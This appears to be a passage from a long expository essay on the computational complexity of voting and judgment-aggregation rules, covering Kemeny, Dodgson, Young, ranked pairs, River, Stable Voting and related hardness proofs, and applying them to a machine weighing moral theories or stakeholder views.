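We can draw the majorities as a graph with a point for each option and an arrow from x to y, weighted by the margin, if a majority prefers x to y. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. The arrows that a ranking overrides form such a set, because all the others point down the ranking and cannot form a cycle. Conversely, if removing a set of arrows leaves no cycles, we can rank the options so that every remaining arrow points down, and this ranking overrides only arrows in the set. Finding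 a Kemeny ranking is therefore the same as finding a feedback arc set of minimum total weight.

This equivalence alone doesn't prove that Kemeny's rule is hard. A reduction has to start with an arbitrary graph and produce voters, and it isn't obvious that every graph is the majority graph of some profile. David McGarvey showed in 1953 that it is, as long as no two options have arrows in both directions. For an arrow from x to y in a graph with three other options u, v and w, McGarvey's construction adds two voters:

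- one who ranks the options x, y, u, v, w;
- one who ranks them w, v, u, x, y.

Two voters represent each arrow from x to y in the graph. Both rank x above y, and they disagree about every other pair, so their votes give x a margin of 2 over y and cancel elsewhere. The voters for all the arrows reproduce the graph with weight 2 on each arrow, so the graph has a feedback arc set of at most k arrows if and only if some ranking overrides margins totaling at most 2k.

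Richard Karp proved the feedback arc set problem NP-complete in 1972 by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing a few points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen endpoint. Karp's reduction replaces each point v with an arrow from v to a new point v′, and each link between v and w with arrows from v′ to w and from w′ to v. Every link then creates the cycle v, v′, w, w′, v. Removing the arrow from v to v′ corresponds to choosing v, and it breaks the cycles created by all of v's links. Combining Karp's reduction with McGarvey's voters shows that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, a result John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick published in 1989.

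### Naming the winner and checking the ranking

A machine that must act may need only the top option, but finding it is no easier in general. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether a given option x wins under Kemeny's rule is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. A computer can decide this with one batch of queries to an NP solver. For each possible number k of pairwise disagreements with the input rankings, one query checks whether any ranking has at most k, and another checks whether any ranking with x on top does. Option x wins if the lowest k that passes is the same for both checks.

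*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) concludes that Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Young's rules are "unlikely to be useful in practice", since people should be able to check quickly who won any real election. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which does not rule out exact answers when there are few options.

Checking a complete ranking is hard too. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether a given ranking has the lowest possible Kemeny score is coNP-complete, as Olivier Hudry had conjectured. Their proof uses the reductions just described, but starts from the problem of deciding whether a given vertex cover is as small as possible. A critic who finds a ranking with a lower score can prove a machine wrong by computing both scores, but an operator whose machine is right has no equally short proof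 in general, unless NP = coNP.

### Why the Borda rule is easy

If a profile has no Condorcet cycle and no ties, a program can find the Kemeny ranking by following every majority, because the resulting ranking overrides none of them. Computing a Kemeny ranking can be hard only if the profile has cycles. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) makes this connection more precise by splitting the majority margins into two parts.

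The first part comes from the Borda rule. Each option's total is the sum of its margins against all the others. In the example, the totals are 0.10 for a, 0.20 for b and −0.30 for c, which puts the options in the same order as their Borda scores. The Borda part of the margin of x over y is the difference between their totals, divided by the number of options. The rest of the margin is the cyclic part, which consists entirely of flows around cycles.

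| Pair | Margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| b over c | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| c over a | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |

If the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking as the Borda rule and is just as easy to compute. In the example, the cyclic part is larger and reverses the order of a and b.

To find where the hardness begins, Zwicker studies a family of rules in which voters sort the options into tiers and the rule returns tiers as well. The family includes Borda, approval voting and Kemeny's rule. If the output has only two tiers, the cyclic part has no effect, because any cycle goes from the upper tier to the lower one as often as it goes back. With three tiers, a cycle can go down in two steps and return in one, so two of its arrows agree with the output and only one disagrees. Computing the output then requires choosing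 which cycles to accommodate, and Zwicker proves that this is NP-hard once the voters and the output both use three tiers.

A machine might well sort actions into just three tiers (recommended, acceptable and forbidden), and combining several theories' verdicts by this method would already be hard in the worst case. Kemeny's rule is easy when the majorities form no cycle, but the three-tier rule stays hard, because the Borda part can outweigh a cyclic part that still affects the best sorting.

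### From many voters to four

McGarvey's construction uses two voters per arrow, so a graph with 30 options and an arrow between every pair needs 870 voters. Later constructions use fewer, but *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) points out that the number must still grow almost in proportion to the number of options, so no fixed number of voters can produce every graph. A machine would probably consult a few moral theories about many possible actions, so the 1989 result left open whether the machine's problem was hard.

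Cynthia Dwork and colleagues faced the same question in 2001 when they studied how to combine results from a few search engines that each rank many web pages. They proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with only four voters. Their proof contained a small error, which other researchers corrected in 2009. Bachmeier and colleagues later gave a much shorter proof.

It starts by placing a new option in the middle of every arrow, so that an arrow from x to y becomes one from x to e and one from e to y. This doesn't change how many arrows we must remove to break all the cycles, since removing either half has the same effect as removing the original arrow. Four voters can produce the new graph. The first two agree only that each original option ranks above the midpoints of its outgoing arrows. Both list each original option with those midpoints directly below it, but they put these groups in opposite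 orders. The other two use the same method to agree only that each original option ranks below the midpoints of its incoming arrows.

The problem is easy with two equally weighted voters, because any ranking that preserves everything they agree on is optimal, including each voter's own. If the problem is hard for some number of voters, it is also hard for that number plus two, because two added voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel each other out. The hardness result for four voters therefore extends to every larger even number.

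Hardness for odd numbers of voters took longer to prove. An odd number of equally weighted voters cannot tie, so every pair of options has an arrow, and a reduction can no longer leave arrows out. Graph theorists call such a graph a tournament. Whether the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard on tournaments was open from 1992 until 2006, when several researchers proved that it is. Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven voters are enough to produce the tournaments in a version of Vincent Conitzer's proof, which left the cases of three and five voters unresolved.

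### Three voters

In July, *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled both cases. The proof is a reduction from Max-Cut, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network's points can be divided into two sides so that at least k links cross between them. It turns any network into three rankings whose lowest Kemeny cost determines the largest possible number of crossing links.

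Each point i of the network becomes a group of six blocks, A to F, and each block contains M options, where M is a very large number. Earlier blocks beat later ones, with three exceptions: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Three voters can produce this pattern by ranking the blocks as follows:

- A, E, F, B, C, D
- B, D, F, A, C, E
- C, D, E, A, B, F

Every majority is two to one. The arrows contain three cycles with no arrow in common (A, B, D; B, C, E; and C, D, F), so any ranking of the blocks must override at least three arrows. Exactly two of the 720 possible orders override only three: A, B, C, D, E, F and D, A, E, B, F, C. The group therefore works as a switch, with the first order representing the left side of the cut and the second the right side.

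The first and third voters list the groups from 1 to n and the second lists them from n to 1, so a majority prefers every option in an earlier group to every option in a later one. An optimal ranking keeps the groups in that order and sets each switch to one of its two positions.

The links of the network supply the rest of the cost. For a link between points i and j, with i before j, the reduction adds two options, ℓ and r. In group i, ℓ loses to block A and beats the other five. If the group is in its left order, ℓ can sit just below A and agree with every majority in the group. In the right order, D stands above A, so at least one block is on the wrong side of ℓ. Group j gives ℓ a similar advantage if it is in its left order. Option r has the opposite pattern and costs less if at least one endpoint is on the right. The lowest possible costs against the blocks, in units of M and with d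 standing for j − i, are:

| Side of i | Side of j | Cost of ℓ | Cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 3d + 2 | 3d + 1 | 6d + 3 |
| Left | Right | 3d + 2 | 3d | 6d + 2 |
| Right | Left | 3d + 2 | 3d | 6d + 2 |
| Right | Right | 3d + 3 | 3d | 6d + 3 |

Each link that crosses the cut thus lowers the total by M. M is large enough that putting two blocks in the wrong order, which adds M² to the total, adds more than all the links together could subtract. The comparisons among the ℓ and r options add less than M altogether, so they cannot cancel the effect of even one link.

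The reduction must still place ℓ and r in the three voters' rankings. The first voter places them inside group i, the third inside group j, and the second inside the group halfway between. Renumbering the points first ensures that there is a group exactly halfway. In group i, the second and third voters' preferences about ℓ and r cancel out, so the first voter's placement decides which blocks ℓ and r beat. In group j, the third voter's placement decides this in the same way. The reduction can therefore set the pattern at each end of a link separately, using only three voters.

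GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents, found the original version of this proof in July 2026 after working alone for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. Peters had been asking language models about the five-voter case for some time, with little success. This time, Peters gave the model the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and warned it not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters. The switch in that version of the proof had 26 parts instead of six.

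Peters then had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify the proof over many rounds. Claude made little progress on the three-voter case, but GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra used its notes and scripts to find a three-voter reduction in about four more hours. Peters simplified it further, wrote the paper, and worked with Claude models to formalize the reduction's correctness in the proof checker Lean.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the same theorem independently and had nearly finished the manuscript when Peters's paper appeared. This proof also starts from Max-Cut and uses groups of six blocks with two optimal orders, though the details differ. Madarasi also shows that, with three voters, deciding whether an option wins is Θ₂ᵖ-complete and checking a proposed ranking is coNP-complete. Peters had called the Θ₂ᵖ-completeness result likely.

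Combining the distances differently doesn't avoid the hardness. A designer might prefer the ranking that minimizes the largest distance from any voter, so that no stakeholder or theory fares too badly. Both papers report that finding this ranking is also NP-hard for three voters. According to Peters, minimizing the sum of the squared distances is NP-hard for three voters too. That rule behaves more like an average of the rankings, whereas Kemeny's rule behaves like a median.

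### From voters to credences

For a machine that is uncertain between moral theories, these results imply that the difficulty of finding a Kemeny ranking depends on the number of theories and their credences. If one theory has a credence above one half, its ordering of every pair has majority weight, so its ranking is the Kemeny ranking and no search is necessary. This covers any two theories with unequal credences. If the two credences are equal, either theory's ranking is optimal.

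Kemeny's rule is easy to compute when one theory has a credence above one half, but it then gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory, which MacAskill and colleagues reject for ignoring the other theories. Suppose one theory has a credence of 0.51 and ranks the options a, b, c, and another has a credence of 0.49 and ranks them b, c, a. Kemeny's rule chooses a, as every Condorcet rule must, although the second theory ranks a last and both theories rank b in the top two. The Borda rule chooses b, which scores 1.49 to a's 1.02.

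Three theories are enough to make Kemeny's rule hard when none has a majority of the credence. Three theories with credences of one third each are equivalent to three voters, so no polynomial-time algorithm finds the Kemeny ranking for every such profile unless P = NP. The proofs do not directly cover a fixed set of unequal credences such as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, where any two theories still outweigh the third but the margin depends on which one is outweighed. But a program that accepts any credences has to handle equal ones, so the general problem for three theories is NP-hard.

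With three theories and ten actions, a program can still try every ranking quickly. The profiles in the proofs are far larger. Peters's construction turns a network of two linked points into a vote over about two billion options, because Peters chose M to keep the proof simple. Madarasi's construction uses fewer options, but it still needs 61,460 for a network of five points that are all linked to each other, and anyone could find that network's largest cut by hand. Smaller hard profiles may exist, but neither paper gives a reason to expect that three theories and a short list of actions would be hard to compute.

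The profiles are also unusual in how much the voters disagree. In both constructions, there is no pair of options that all three voters rank the same way. Moral theories often agree, for example that a harmless joke is better than a murder, which raises the question of how much agreement would make the problem easy.

### A threshold at two thirds

Madarasi answers this question for profiles of q equally weighted rankings in which, for each pair of options, at least s rankings agree on the order. For any fixed q of at least 3 and s of at least q/2, finding the lowest cost is NP-hard if 3s ≤ 2q and takes polynomial time if 3s > 2q.

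The easy side has a short proof. Suppose the majorities formed a cycle of x over y, y over z and z over x. At least s rankings would support each of these three preferences, giving at least 3s instances of support. But a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three, so the total cannot exceed 2q. If 3s is greater than 2q, such a cycle is impossible. Any tournament with a cycle contains a cycle of three, so the majorities then form no cycles of any length, and the program only has to follow them.

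For the hard side, when s is greater than q/2, Madarasi starts with a hard profile of three rankings, makes 2s − q copies of each, and adds 2q − 3s pairs of opposite rankings. With q = 10 and s = 6, this means two copies of each ranking and two opposite pairs, for a total of ten. Every pair of options then has a majority of exactly six to four, and the optimal rankings are the same as before. (If s is exactly q/2, a separate construction is necessary.)

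| Rankings (q) | Hard if the guaranteed agreement is | Easy from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 to 66 | 67 |

The proof for the easy side also works with credences. If, for every pair, theories with a combined credence above two thirds agree on the order, there is no cycle and the Kemeny ranking follows immediately. This guarantee is of little use for a machine with only a few theories. With three equally credible theories, all three must give the same ranking. With four, at least three must agree on each pair. A single controversial pair is enough to lose the guarantee, but that does not by itself make a particular profile hard. In the 20-voter example, the majorities have credences of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60. Two of these are below two thirds, but a program still needs to compare only six rankings.

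## Why are Dodgson's and Young's rules hard, and which Condorcet rules are easy?

Kemeny's rule leaves the votes as they are and selects a ranking close to them. Dodgson's and Young's rules choose the option that needs the smallest change to the votes to beat all the others. Dodgson described the idea in an 1876 pamphlet, almost certainly without having read Condorcet. He proposed swapping adjacent options in voters' rankings, and in 1977 Peyton Young proposed removing voters instead.

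In the 20-voter example, option a has 8 votes against c and needs 11 for a majority. Seven voters rank the options b, c, a, so swapping c and a in three of these rankings gives a the votes it needs. Under Young's rule, removing five of these seven voters leaves 15, who prefer a to c by 8 to 7.

| Option | Its one defeat | Swaps needed (Dodgson) | Removals needed (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 to 12 against c | 3 | 5 |
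| b | 7 to 13 against a | 4 | 7 |
| c | 5 to 15 against b | 6 | 11 |

Both rules choose a, as Kemeny's rule does. The arithmetic is easy because each option loses to only one rival, so the number of swaps is half the losing margin plus one, and the number of removals is the losing margin plus one. When an option loses to several rivals, each swap or removal may help against only some of them, so a program has to find a good combination.

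### Swaps and timetables

Dodgson's rule is hard because each voter's judgments must still form a ranking after the changes. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) describes a simplified version that drops this requirement and counts how many individual pairwise judgments would have to change, even if a voter's judgments then form a cycle. A program can compute that number by adding up the votes an option lacks against each rival. Under the real rule, an option that a voter ranks fourth must pass the third and second options before it can pass the first, and some of those swaps may not help because the option already beats those rivals.

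Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that finding a Dodgson winner is NP-hard. In *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi calls it a "delicious paradox" that a winner's term of office might end before anyone knew who had won. A later proof by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, starts from a matching problem that we can illustrate with a school timetable. A school has ten classes, ten teachers and ten rooms, and a list of permitted combinations of one class, one teacher and one room. The problem is to decide whether the school can choose ten combinations from the list that use every class, teacher and room exactly once. In general, this problem is NP-complete.

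The reduction creates an option for each class, teacher and room, plus two fillers and an option x whose score will give the answer. Each permitted combination becomes a voter who ranks all the other classes, teachers and rooms first, then a filler, then the combination's own room, teacher and class, with x directly below the class. Further voters put x first, just enough of them to leave x exactly one vote short against each of the 30 classes, teachers and rooms.

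Each swap gains x one vote against one rival, so x needs at least 30 swaps. Exactly 30 are enough only if every swap gains a vote that x needs. Because x can reach a room only by first passing a class and a teacher, it must then rise three places in each of ten rankings without passing the same rival twice, and those ten rankings give a timetable. If no timetable exists, x needs 31 swaps, which can take it to the top of a single ranking, past all 30 rivals and one filler. A program that could distinguish a score of 30 from a score of 31 would therefore solve the timetable problem.

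### Removals and committees

Removing a voter changes every pairwise contest at once, so it may remove a vote against x in one contest and a vote for x in another. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, 2001) uses this to encode set packing, the problem of choosing as many sets as possible from a collection so that no two overlap. An example is finding the largest number of committees that can meet at the same time if nobody can attend two meetings.

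Their profile has an option for each person, a filler f and the option x. It includes:

- for each committee, a committee voter who ranks its members first, then f, then x, then everyone else;
- two supporters, who rank x first and f below all the people;
- a supply of balancing voters, who rank all the people above x, and x above f.

Suppose we want x to become the Condorcet winner with three committee voters still in the election. All three prefer f to x, so at least four other voters must stay to outvote them. Two can be supporters, but the other two must be balancing voters, who prefer every person to x. Among these seven voters, x beats both f and anyone who sits on just one of the three committees by 4 to 3, but loses by 3 to 4 to anyone who sits on two. So x can keep seven voters only if no two of the three committees share a member, so that all three can meet at once. If at most k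 committees can meet at once, x can keep at most 2k + 1 voters.

### Comparing the winner with every rival

These constructions show that computing one option's score is hard. Deciding who won is harder still, because it also depends on every rival's score. *A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) states the condition for x to win under Young's rule: for some number d, removing at most d voters makes x the Condorcet winner, and removing d − 1 or fewer voters cannot do the same for any rival. A list of the removed voters proves the first part, but the second part is a claim about every set of fewer than d voters. In the 20-voter example, it covers 6,196 ways of removing four or fewer voters, although the margins in that example settle the question without a search.

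Bartholdi and colleagues left open whether the Dodgson winner problem belongs to NP. In 1997 Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that it is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Membership in Θ₂ᵖ is the easy part of the proof, because one batch of questions to an NP solver is enough to find every option's score, much as with Kemeny's rule. For three options and 20 voters, the batch contains about 120 questions.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that the problem is among the hardest in the class by using a test devised by Klaus Wagner. The test starts with an even number of timetable problems, listed with the solvable ones first. A problem is Θ₂ᵖ-hard if a polynomial-time translation can turn every such list into an instance whose answer shows whether the number of solvable timetables is odd. The reduction above turns each timetable into an election where x's score is one of two neighbouring numbers, such as 30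 if the timetable is solvable and 31 if not. The timetables are then paired in order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If the number of solvable timetables is even, both timetables in each pair have the same answer. If it is odd, exactly one pair has a solvable timetable followed by an unsolvable one, which adds one to the total score of the even-numbered elections. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed how to combine elections so that their scores add up, and how to merge the odd-numbered and even-numbered totals into a single election whose winner depends on which total is lower.

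For Young's rule, Rothe and colleagues encode two collections of committees in one profile, so that comparing the scores of x and a rival y amounts to comparing how many committees from each collection can meet at once. This comparison is Θ₂ᵖ-complete for the same reason that comparing the largest cliques in two networks is. They prevent other options from winning by replacing each one with many copies and rotating the order of the copies from voter to voter, so that no copy can be the Condorcet winner among more than one voter.

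If Dodgson's or Young's winner problem were only NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP, would collapse to NP, which computer scientists strongly suspect does not happen. Before 1997, the known complete problems for Θ₂ᵖ were mostly artificial, such as deciding whether an odd number of formulas in a list are satisfiable. Dodgson's winner problem is a natural one, and he described it almost a century before complexity theory existed.

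### Few theories and divisible credences

Dodgson's and Young's rules are much easier than Kemeny's when there are few voters. With three voters, deciding whether an option wins under Kemeny's rule is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, and Madarasi proved the same for deciding whether one option precedes another in some optimal ranking. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that Dodgson's rule takes polynomial time for any fixed number of voters. Only moving an option up can help it, so with 30 options and three voters there are at most 30³ = 27,000 combinations of positions to try for each option. Young's rule is easier still, since there are only eight ways to keep or remove three voters.

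Unequal credences raise a different problem, because both rules count whole voters. A machine could represent credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 as 8, 7 and 5 voters, or as 800, 700 and 500. This choice should not affect the result, but Peter Fishburn showed in 1977 that under both rules, replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies can change the winner. His example for Dodgson's rule has only seven voters and eight options.

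Fishburn's remedy is to let a swap apply to a fraction of a voter, which suits credences well. In the example, option a ties with c if a swap moves a above c in 0.10 of the credence, and b and c need swaps in 0.15 and 0.25 to tie with the options that beat them. Any larger amount gives a strict majority. Rothe and colleagues proved that linear programming, a standard method for optimizing over fractions, finds the winner of this version of Dodgson's rule in polynomial time, however many options and voters there are. Young had already shown the same for the fractional version of his own rule.

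The hardness of both rules therefore depends on voters being indivisible. This assumption is natural for people, but a credence in a moral theory can be divided as finely as needed. A designer applying either idea to moral theories would have good reason to choose the divisible version, which is also easy to compute.

### Condorcet rules that are easy to compute

Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that there might be "impracticality theorems" showing that any fair voting rule must sometimes need excessive computation. If "fair" means meeting Young and Levenglick's three conditions, this is true for rules that choose rankings, because only Kemeny's rule meets them and it is hard to compute. If fairness requires only that a Condorcet winner always win, the suggestion is false. For example, the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise is easy to compute.

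That rule does not use the majorities once they form a cycle, but other fast rules do. Copeland's rule counts each option's pairwise victories and defeats but not the size of the majorities, so in the 20-voter example all three options tie with one victory and one defeat each. The Simpson–Kramer method, also known as minimax, chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In the example this is a, whose worst defeat has a margin of 4. But the method's winner can lose to every other option. Suppose three options beat one another in a cycle by margins of 10, and each beats a fourth option by 2. The fourth option has the smallest worst defeat, so it wins.

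The Schulze method, also called Beat Path, avoids this result by comparing chains of majorities. The strength of a chain is its smallest margin, and one option prevails over another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. The winner is an option that no other prevails over. In the 20-voter example, c beats a by 4, but a beats b by 6 and b beats c by 10, so the chain from a to c through b has a strength of 6. Option a therefore prevails over c by 6 to 4. It also prevails over b by 6 to 4, because the chain from b to a through c has a strength of only 4, so a wins.

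A program can find all the strongest chains by taking each option in turn and checking whether going through it gives a stronger chain between any other two. This takes about m³ steps for m options, or 27,000 for 30. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) contrasts this kind of calculation, called a bottleneck path problem, with the search for a best ordering that Kemeny's rule requires. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so a program can build strong chains out of shorter ones. Kemeny's rule adds up all the margins that a ranking overrides, and the best order for a few options may change when others are added.

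### Ranked pairs and the problem of ties

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, comes closer to Kemeny's rule because it produces a ranking. It takes the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked in. In the 20-voter example, it locks in b over c and a over b, then skips c over a. This gives the ranking a, b, c, as Kemeny's rule does.

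If all the margins differ, this takes polynomial time. If some margins are equal, the winner can depend on which of those majorities comes first. Elkind and colleagues note that fixing an order in advance gives a unique winner in polynomial time, but the rule then no longer treats all options alike. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) proves that the fixed-order version is P-complete, which suggests that dividing the work among many processors would not speed it up much.

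Tideman's original rule treats the options alike by returning every option that wins under some order of the tied majorities. Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given option is among these winners is NP-complete, and Bachmeier and colleagues showed that this holds even with eight voters. A program can still find one winner quickly, which may be enough for a machine that only has to act. But *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) points out that even when there is only one winner, it is important to prove that no other tie-breaking order would have changed the result. Otherwise, whoever set the order may have chosen the winner. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) finds that for Copeland's rule, the Simpson–Kramer method and the Schulze method, a program can list all possible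 winners in polynomial time.

Ties between margins are rare in elections with many voters, but almost unavoidable when a machine consults three moral theories. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the only possible margins are 1, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, depending on which theory, if any, disagrees with the other two. Four options make six pairs and ten options make 45, so in either case at least two pairs must have the same margin.

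Another solution is to break ties using one voter's ranking. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes how Thomas Zavist and Tideman did this in 1989, after finding that the original rule can change its result when someone adds near-copies of an option. A machine could use the ranking of the moral theory with the highest credence. With stakeholders, this method would give one person more power than the rest, unless the machine chose that person at random.

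### The River method

Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, add one condition to ranked pairs: the program also skips any majority against an option that has already lost to another. They give an example with four options in which every voter ranks b above a. Here are its majorities, starting with the largest:

| Majority | Ranked pairs | River |
|---|---|---|
| b over a | Locks in | Locks in |
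| b over c | Locks in | Locks in |
| a over c | Locks in | Skips, because c has already lost |
| d over a | Locks in | Skips, because a has already lost |
| c over d | Skips, because d beats a and a beats c | Locks in |
| d over b | Locks in | Skips, because b beats c and c beats d |
| **Winner** | **d** | **b** |

Without option a, ranked pairs would choose b too, so adding a changes the winner from b to d, although everyone prefers b to a. *Split Cycle* (2020) calls options like a spoilers and shows that ranked pairs is vulnerable to them. Nehring and Tarsney made similar complaints about the Borda rule. According to Döring and colleagues, the Schulze method also lets an option that everyone ranks below another affect the result, but River does not if it breaks ties suitably. They add that philosophers have studied the requirement that such options not affect the result for decisions under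 moral uncertainty.

River's result is also easy to defend. The majorities it locks in form a tree with the winner at the top, so exactly one chain leads from the winner to each other option. If somebody objects that a majority prefers d to b, the machine can reply that larger majorities prefer b to c and c to d. Ranked pairs also allows such replies, but they may be hard to find because it can lock in up to m(m − 1)/2 majorities, while River always locks in m − 1.

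River's extra condition also makes ties easier to handle. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2026), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every option that wins under some order of the tied majorities. Suppose x, z and d all beat y by 10, and y has not yet lost to anyone. If none of these majorities could complete a cycle, whichever comes first eliminates y, so the algorithm can rule y out without trying each order. It goes through the majorities once, records whether each option loses under every order, some orders or none, and makes extra checks for possible cycles. It can also produce a tree for each winner. A machine can therefore treat all the options alike without the NP-complete search that ranked pairs requires.

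### Stable Voting

Stable Voting is at the other extreme. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit introduced it in 2023, and a public polling website uses it daily. It builds on their Split Cycle rule, which discards the smallest majority in every cycle and returns every option that is then unbeaten. Split Cycle takes polynomial time but often returns several winners. Stable Voting chooses one of them based on which would win if some rival dropped out.

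A simpler version of the rule considers all the options. In the 20-voter example, a would win without c, b would win without a, and c would win without b. The rule then compares each of these winners with the option that was left out: a loses to c by 4 votes, b loses to a by 6, and c loses to b by 10. Option a has the best margin, so it wins. With more options, finding the winner without c requires the same procedure on a smaller election, and so on.

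Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou (2026), in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*, proved in July that deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete under both versions. They start from formulas such as "there is a value of p such that, for every value of q, there is a value of r that makes this true". Such a formula resembles a game in which one player tries to make the statement true and the other tries to make it false. Their construction gives each variable two options, one for true and one for false, and removing one sets the variable's value. The order of the margins determines which player benefits from each choice, and one of two finalists wins exactly when the formula is true. Unlike ranked pairs, Stable Voting remains hard when no two margins are equal.

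The outcome can also be hard to guess. In a 15-option example from Dickey and colleagues, an option that beats ten others loses under the simpler version, and an option that beats only one other wins. Their program stores the winner for every subset of options, so each extra option doubles its time and memory. It can handle about 30 options. Ten actions have only 1,024 subsets.

Every rule in the table below chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

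| Rule | Deciding whether a given option wins | Main property kept or given up |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda | Polynomial | Inferior copies can change the result when there is a cycle |
| Copeland | Polynomial | Ignores the size of majorities |
| Simpson–Kramer (minimax) | Polynomial | Can choose an option that loses to every other |
| Schulze (Beat Path) | Polynomial | Near-copies do not change the result, but other inferior options can |
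| Split Cycle | Polynomial | Often returns several winners |
| River | Polynomial, even over all tie-breaking orders | Ignores options that everyone ranks below another, if ties are broken suitably |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie-breaking order | Polynomial | Does not treat all options alike |
| Ranked pairs, all tie-breaking orders | NP-complete | Treats options alike, but near-copies can change the result |
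| Dodgson and Young, divisible voters | Polynomial | Copying every voter equally makes no difference |
| Dodgson and Young, whole voters | Θ₂ᵖ-complete; polynomial for a fixed number of voters | Copying every voter equally can change the winner |
| Kemeny | Θ₂ᵖ-complete, even with three voters | Two groups that share a best ranking keep it when they combine |
| Stable Voting | PSPACE-complete | Moving the winner up in a voter's ranking can make it lose |

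## What if stakeholders judge connected statements instead of ranking options?

A ranking records which options a stakeholder prefers but not why. To learn the reasons, a machine could ask stakeholders for yes-or-no judgments on several connected statements and then combine the answers. Judgment aggregation is the study of rules for combining such judgments consistently. It grew out of a puzzle about multi-judge courts that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1993.

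Suppose three stakeholders advise a machine about an action, and the only possible objection to the action is that it causes serious harm. The action is impermissible if it causes serious harm and serious harm would make it impermissible. Otherwise it is permissible.

| | The action causes serious harm | Serious harm makes it impermissible | It is impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
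| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each stakeholder's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. A machine that followed the majority would accept both reasons for calling the action impermissible and still call it permissible. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) retells the court version, in which most judges find that there was a binding contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most find the defendant not guilty.

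Changing the voting threshold does not solve the general problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, when the statements have enough logical connections, no procedure can treat all voters alike, decide every statement by the same test using only the votes on that statement, and always produce a complete and consistent answer. A consistent rule must therefore drop at least one of the other requirements, usually by letting the votes on one statement affect the result for another.

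### Ways to restore consistency

The agenda is the list of statements that people judge. A set of judgments is complete if it contains a yes or no for every statement, and consistent if all the answers can be true together. A constraint is a logical formula that describes how the statements are connected. Three statements allow eight complete sets, and the constraint in the example rules out four of them.

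To see how the main rules differ, suppose there are 20 stakeholders, of whom 8 agree with Ana, 7 with Ben and 5 with Chloe. Then 15 accept the harm claim, 13 accept the principle that serious harm makes the action impermissible, and 12 reject the verdict "impermissible". The majority judgments are still inconsistent.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Takes majority votes on the harm claim and the principle, then deduces the verdict | Impermissible |
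| Kemeny-type (distance-based) | Picks the consistent set with the fewest disagreements with the stakeholders | Impermissible, with 24 disagreements against 26 for the runner-up |
| Slater-type | Picks the consistent set that reverses the fewest majority judgments, whatever their size | A three-way tie, since reversing any one is enough |
| Young-type | Removes the fewest stakeholders needed to make the majority judgments consistent | Impermissible, after four removals |
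| Dodgson-type | Changes the fewest individual judgments needed, keeping each stakeholder consistent | Permissible, after three changes |
| Ranked-agenda | Accepts judgments from the best supported to the least, skipping any that would cause a contradiction | Impermissible |
| Reversal-scoring | Weights each judgment by how many answers its holder would have to change to give it up | Permissible, by 61 points to 60 |

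Even with only three statements, the Dodgson-type and Kemeny-type rules can give different answers about whether the machine may act, because some judgments are easier to change than others. Chloe's group already denies that the action causes serious harm, so its members can give up the principle without changing any other answer. Three such changes leave the principle tied at 10 to 10, and the machine can then reject it. To tie the vote on the verdict, two people would have to switch to "impermissible", and each would also have to accept a premise they now reject, which makes four changes.

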